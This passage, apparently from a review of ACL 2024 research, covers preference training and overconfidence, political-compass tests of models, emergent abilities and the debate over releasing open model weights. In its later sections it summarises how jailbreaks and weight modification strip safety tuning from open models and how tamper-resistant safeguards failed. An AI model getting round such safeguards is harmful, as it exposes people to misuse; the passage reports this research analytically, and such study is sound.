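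Zhou and colleagues traced the overconfidence to preference training. Earlier versions of the GPT-3 and Llama-2 models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions with preference training expressed certainty more often. An open scoring model of the kind used in this training gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. In the human ratings used to train that scoring model, 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones contained phrases of doubt.

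The last difference is statistically significant but small, and it may not reflect a bias against uncertainty. In the first experiment, answers that expressed uncertainty were wrong more often, so raters may have rejected some of them for being wrong. However, the scoring model penalised uncertain wording even when no answer was attached. A model trained on those scores would learn to leave out expressions of uncertainty, whether or not the raters intended that.

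### Can a questionnaire measure a model's values?

Questions about values, unlike factual ones, have no correct answer to compare with the model's, and two papers differed widely on what researchers can learn from asking models such questions.

*ValueBench* (2024) uses psychological testing methods to measure models' values. It draws on established questionnaires to cover hundreds of values with thousands of labelled statements, and puts them to models in scenarios based on real conversations with AI. The six models tested all shared some value orientations, while others were particular to one model.

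Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, doubted that such results describe anything stable. They studied the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". People choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and the test places them on a left–right economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian social scale. The team found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

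All ten models in the new study often declined to choose when they were free to answer as they liked. Four of them, including all but one of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave none for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, the models stressed that they could not express an opinion in 95 and gave arguments for both sides in 63. Forcing a model to choose therefore hides its most typical response.

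Small changes in wording also changed the results. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). The shifts between paraphrases were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Across ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

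The last experiment asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B to write freely, for example in a blog post, while still taking a clear side. The usual answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral-7B, and never changed the other way. Röttger and colleagues report that most of these changes moved the models toward economically right-wing and libertarian positions. But a real difference in politics should produce changes in both directions, so the format probably affects how readily a model agrees with any statement.

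In the questionnaires' favour, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every paraphrase, so the test may well detect a general leaning even though it can't place a model precisely. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the settings where people use them, checking many wordings, and limiting any conclusion to the setting tested. *ValueBench* partly follows the first recommendation by using conversational scenarios, but a general profile of a model's values is the kind of conclusion they warn against.

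The paper by Röttger and colleagues appeared in the main conference's long-paper volume, according to its ACL Anthology record, which lists no award. According to an Intel announcement, reposted by IN2P3 as *ACL 2024 Outstanding Paper Awarded to Intel Labs Collaboration* (2024), a long paper by researchers from the same five institutions won an Outstanding Paper award. That is almost certainly the same paper.

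Later researchers have kept using the test, but more carefully. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and presents its findings only as positions on that test. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) repeats the objection that real users rarely restrict a model to a single word. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), Haller, Vamvas and colleagues got more stable results by including human survey responses as examples in the prompt. This should make models easier to compare, although the examples could also influence the opinions being measured.

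### Do new abilities appear without warning?

One paper from Bangkok, on emergent abilities, made a much larger claim and was covered in the general press. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined these as abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. According to that paper, nobody could predict them just by extending the trend from smaller models. This matters for safety because a developer might train a larger model and discover a dangerous ability that earlier tests gave no sign of.

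In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Sheng Lu and colleagues argued that in-context learning, together with memory and skill with language, accounts for both what the models could do and what they could not. In-context learning is a model's ability to do a task by following a few examples in its prompt. The team, led by Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt and Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath, ran more than 1,000 experiments on tasks that the models had not been trained for. On one of these, a test about social situations called Social IQA, earlier researchers had taken better-than-chance scores as a sign that models knew about social life. Lu and colleagues attributed the scores to in-context learning instead.

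The University of Bath went much further in its press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), calling language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. Tayyar Madabushi said that regulation based on existential threats would be premature. Gurevych was more careful, saying in a comment published by both universities that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". TU Darmstadt said in the headline of *LLMs* (2024) that independent, complex thinking was "not (yet)" possible.

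The release's conclusion does not follow from the experiments. Explaining an ability by in-context learning does not show that anyone could have predicted it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes sudden jumps with scale from learning from a prompt, and a model could show both. Sunita Sarawagi noted in the abstract of her keynote that models picked up in-context learning itself without explicit training for it, and that researchers still only partly understand why it works.

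An ability can also be dangerous without appearing unprompted, since a person who wants to misuse a model can supply the instructions and examples. The release conceded that misuse was possible, but calling models "inherently controllable" is hard to reconcile with the success of Zeng and colleagues' persuasion attack on GPT-4. Experiments on existing models also could not rule out dangerous abilities in later ones.

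Subbarao Kambhampati was similarly sceptical in his keynote, but he made no claim about safety. In his abstract in the Association for Computational Linguistics proceedings, he describes the models as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model is an old, simple language model that predicts each word from the few before it. In his view, language models retrieve something close to what they have read, and people mistake the fluent style for reasoning or planning. He proposed checking programs that would test a language model's ideas against an explicit model of the problem. Language models could help write that explicit model, with some human involvement.

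The forecast in the Bath release failed within a year. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the best public models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that this length had been doubling about every seven months. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so nobody could have put their solutions in a prompt for the models to imitate.

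Lu and colleagues may still have been right about the models they tested. The new results do not prove that AI threatens humanity's existence, but they remove the main reason the university gave for ruling out that threat. Kambhampati's description of the models as retrieval systems has become hard to defend. His advice to check their output is easier to defend, since a model that finishes a task only half the time is not guaranteed to get it right.

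## What did the conference say about open models and their risks?

Researchers can check a model's answers without knowing how its developers built it, but they usually need that information to explain the answers. In early 2024, the developers of the strongest models kept most of it secret. In response, the organisers of ACL 2024 chose openness as the conference's special theme.

### Why the organisers chose openness

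The complaint about closed models was mainly scientific. Many researchers were using LLMs through closed interfaces, sending prompts to a company's server and getting text back without seeing the model or its training data. This makes experiments hard to repeat. The goal-prioritisation defence, for example, produced very different results on two versions of GPT-4 released seven months apart.

Secret training data also makes scores hard to trust. ACL's call for papers warned that the data might include test questions. Earlier that year, the association's European conference gave a prize to "Leak, Cheat, Repeat", a paper on this problem in closed models, according to EACL's *Best Paper Awards* (2024). Open weights alone don't solve this problem. Outsiders could cite the overlap between Llama 2's training data and MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, because Meta had reported it.

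The call invited papers on the advantages "(and risks, if any)" of releasing software, data and models, and on the risks, "scientific and societal", of not releasing them. It used "if any" only for the risks of release, so the organisers evidently thought that withholding was risky and were less sure that release was. They also said they wanted to promote open models. But the call welcomed position papers, so an author could have argued against open release.

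The theme track received 55 submissions, according to the program chairs' message in the Association for Computational Linguistics proceedings. The main conference accepted 22 (40%) and Findings another 16 (29%). The overall main conference rate was 21.3%, or 32.1% without papers whose authors dropped out after the reviews. The chairs did not explain how they counted the 55, but if they left out such papers, 32.1% is the fairer comparison. With only 55 papers, chance alone could move the theme's 40% by about 13 points either way, so theme papers may have had no advantage. They made up 2.3% of main conference papers, not far from the share for safety in the narrow sense.

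### What the award-winning projects released

Openness was more prominent among the awards. According to the ACL Anthology, *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) won a Best Theme Paper Award, *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) won a Best Resource Paper Award, and *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) won a Best Paper Award. OLMo is a language model, and Dolma is the text its developers trained it on. Both came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, and its university partners. Aya, a multilingual model, came from a collaboration led by Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm.

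| Project | What the team released | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, training data, code, logs and more than 500 intermediate versions | Apache 2.0 for code and weights |
| Dolma | Three trillion tokens of English text, and the tools for preparing it | ODC-By for the text, Apache 2.0 for the tools |
| Aya | A 13-billion-parameter model for 101 languages, and its instruction data | Apache 2.0 for the model |

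All of these licences allow commercial use. The larger OLMo model averaged 69.3% on eight standard tests, close to open-weight models of the day such as Llama 2, which averaged 70.5% at the same size. Researchers could study OLMo in much more detail than Llama 2, which was available only as a finished model. They could reconstruct exactly which text OLMo saw at each step of training, and use the intermediate versions to see when a behaviour first appeared.

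Soldaini and colleagues filtered the training text for harmful content. They trained two small classifiers to score web sentences for hate and for sexual or obscene content, and deleted those that scored above a threshold. A strict threshold removed about 29% to 35% of the text, and a lenient one removed 5.5% to 7.3%. Small test models generally performed better after strict filtering, but the team chose the lenient threshold because they needed the text to reach their target size. They planned to start with more web pages next time and filter more strictly. Another drawback of strict filtering is that toxicity detectors are known to treat minority groups unfairly.

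Groeneveld and colleagues measured how much later training reduced toxic output from OLMo, their open 7-billion-parameter model. On ToxiGen, a test built from statements about minority groups, the original model produced toxic text 81.4% of the time. Training it to follow instructions cut this to 14.4%, and preference training cut it to 1.7%. The team released all three versions, so anyone who wants the untuned model can download it instead of jailbreaking a tuned one.

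Üstün and colleagues tried to teach their model, Aya, to refuse harmful requests in many languages. They gave an early version of Aya a safety instruction along with each harmful request and collected its refusals. They then trained a new version, Aya Safe, on the requests and refusals without the instruction. Human annotators judged the answers to 120 new harmful requests in English, Arabic and Hindi. Aya gave harmful answers to 89–90% of them and Aya Safe to 4–11%.

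The safety training lowered scores on general tests by 0.2 to 3.2 points. When people compared answers to ordinary requests, they preferred Aya's in 36% of cases and Aya Safe's in 28%, and rated the rest equal. These losses seem small compared with the large reduction in harmful answers. But the team measured that reduction with plain requests, without professional jailbreaks, and had translated them from English, so they may miss what speakers of other languages consider harmful. The paper announces the release under the name Aya, which it uses for the version without the safety training, so users should probably assume that the model they download will answer most harmful requests.

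**Personal data and copyright.** The Dolma team used text patterns to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. It masked them in documents that contained five or fewer and deleted documents that contained more. Software that recognises other kinds of personal information was too slow for a collection this size, so names and home addresses presumably remain. The team also left out Books3, a book collection that was the subject of copyright lawsuits and that Meta had used for the first LLaMA model.

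Soldaini and colleagues said they removed personal data because they were going to publish the collection, a step earlier developers had rarely discussed. Openness seems to have made these developers more careful. They also promised a way for people to request removal of their data, though this can't remove it from copies that others have already downloaded.

Both Allen Institute teams documented their choices in detail, including ones that did not work out well. However, Soldaini and colleagues could not fully describe what Dolma contains, because nobody can read three trillion tokens. Groeneveld and colleagues left out detailed records of failed training runs, citing lack of space, though other developers would probably have found them useful.

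### How open is language research in practice?

These projects were unusually thorough. Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024) read 355 papers published between 2015 and 2023 for their poster, *Shoulders of Giants*, to see how often NLP researchers share their data, code and models. Nearly all the papers (98.9%) reused something from earlier work. But among papers in the field's main conferences and journals that produced something new, 44% did not mention whether the authors would release it. The figure was 33% at LREC, a conference devoted to language resources, and 67% at workshops and smaller venues.

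Researchers who promised to release their data or code didn't always do so either. At LREC, 36% of the papers that promised data gave no link to it. The team then followed the links in 430 papers from 2020 to 2023 that had promised a release. Most links to code worked, but the team often couldn't find the data because the link was missing, the page was dead or the repository was empty. This was especially common for languages with few resources.

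The percentages do not describe a typical ACL paper because Ranathunga and colleagues took about 20 papers from each of six groups of languages at each type of venue, so rarely studied languages make up far more of the sample than of the field. They clicked each link only once, which could overstate the failures. They also counted a repository as complete if it had any relevant files, which could understate them. The team released its code but not its records on individual papers, so readers cannot check each judgement.

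Researchers also depend heavily on what companies choose to share. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Will Aitken and colleagues examined 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, another of the association's conferences, and counted how often they cited models, data and other contributions from industry. Industry's share of the citations was at least three times what they would have expected from its share of the ACL Anthology as a whole. Companies may be steering the field's research, or they may just make the tools researchers find most useful. Aitken and colleagues said their count did not prove corporate capture.

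The award-winning projects shared some of this dependence. The OLMo team trained its chat versions partly on text generated by other models, and used computing power from AMD and MosaicML, among others. Aya started from mT5, a model released by Google. Üstün and colleagues noticed that an early version of Aya, when refusing, often introduced itself as a model trained by Cohere. They concluded that it had picked up its refusals from Cohere's Command model, which had written some of Aya's training examples. Aya's released weights and data do not show how Cohere taught Command to refuse.

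### The case against releasing weights

Two other papers in the Bangkok proceedings suggest that the call's "if any" was too casual. Hangfan Zhang and colleagues found that safety tuning does not reliably stop someone who controls how an open model runs from misusing it. Zhanhui Zhou and colleagues, in *Emulated Disalignment*, found that people with access to the weights can even use a model's safety tuning for harmful purposes.

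These results matter more because a release can't be undone. A company that discovers misuse of a hosted model can fix the model, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can do none of this for those copies. Before release, it therefore has to judge correctly everything the model could help someone do, including with tools and techniques that don't exist yet. If it is wrong, the harm may fall on people who had no say in the decision.

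This argument applies even if the models of 2024 were not dangerous. A 7-billion-parameter model from that year probably let a determined person do little that they couldn't have done without it. The worry is that if researchers treat full release as good practice, they will continue it as models improve. Opponents of release can also argue that science doesn't require it, since a developer could give vetted researchers supervised access to the weights.

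One reply is that research on defences needs open weights. SafeDecoding and GradSafe both need access to a model's internals, so neither team could have developed its method through an ordinary chat interface. Supervised access might have been enough, but it lets the developer decide who may study its product and on what terms. Groeneveld and colleagues argued that openness speeds up work on harms by letting more people try different approaches. This is a good reason for some capable models to be open, but a weaker reason for releasing every model, since both defence teams worked with models that were already available.

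Another reply is that a release should be judged by how much more harm it makes possible, given the closed models, open models and other tools people already have. Closed models in 2023 were not secure either, as the persuasion attack on GPT-4 showed. The OLMo team used a version of this argument, pointing out that comparable models were already available under permissive licences, so a stricter licence for OLMo would not remove the risk.

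This argument seems right for OLMo. It is weaker for the first developer to release a model with a new and dangerous ability, because people have nothing comparable to use instead. It can also mislead when many developers rely on it in turn, since each can point to the model released just before its own. The total risk may then grow greatly through steps that all look small.

### How the debate has developed

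The US government adopted the idea of added risk less than two weeks before the conference. On 30 July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting them at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, judge it against set thresholds and be ready to act. This position is more balanced than the ACL call, although waiting for evidence is risky when a release can't be reversed.

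Events in 2025 favoured the release of open models. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best public model on many tests. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models, and in August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The Allen Institute kept publishing new versions of OLMo with their training data.

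OpenAI's release included a practical test of how much risk gpt-oss added. Its researchers assumed that someone would try to remove the safeguards, so they trained the model themselves to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, one of the company's closed models, and at most slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. This test is a much better basis for a decision than testing only whether the original model refuses. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and it could cover only the methods its researchers thought to try.

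DeepSeek's success also gave US officials a new reason to worry about open models. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The gap matters most for businesses that run such a model without modifying it, and less for skilled attackers, who could try to strip the refusals from any open-weight model. The concern has continued in 2026.

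Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive changes to a model's weights. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in August 2024 that a special form of training could make a model resist attempts to retrain it for harm. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that such protections could fail after small changes to the test. A comparison by Li and colleagues showed that refusals in open-weight models could still be fragile in 2026.

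A more promising approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as the Dolma team did with toxic text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted attempts to teach them this knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, and the filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities. The models could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so filtering protects much less against a user who already has the right documents or can connect the model to a search tool.
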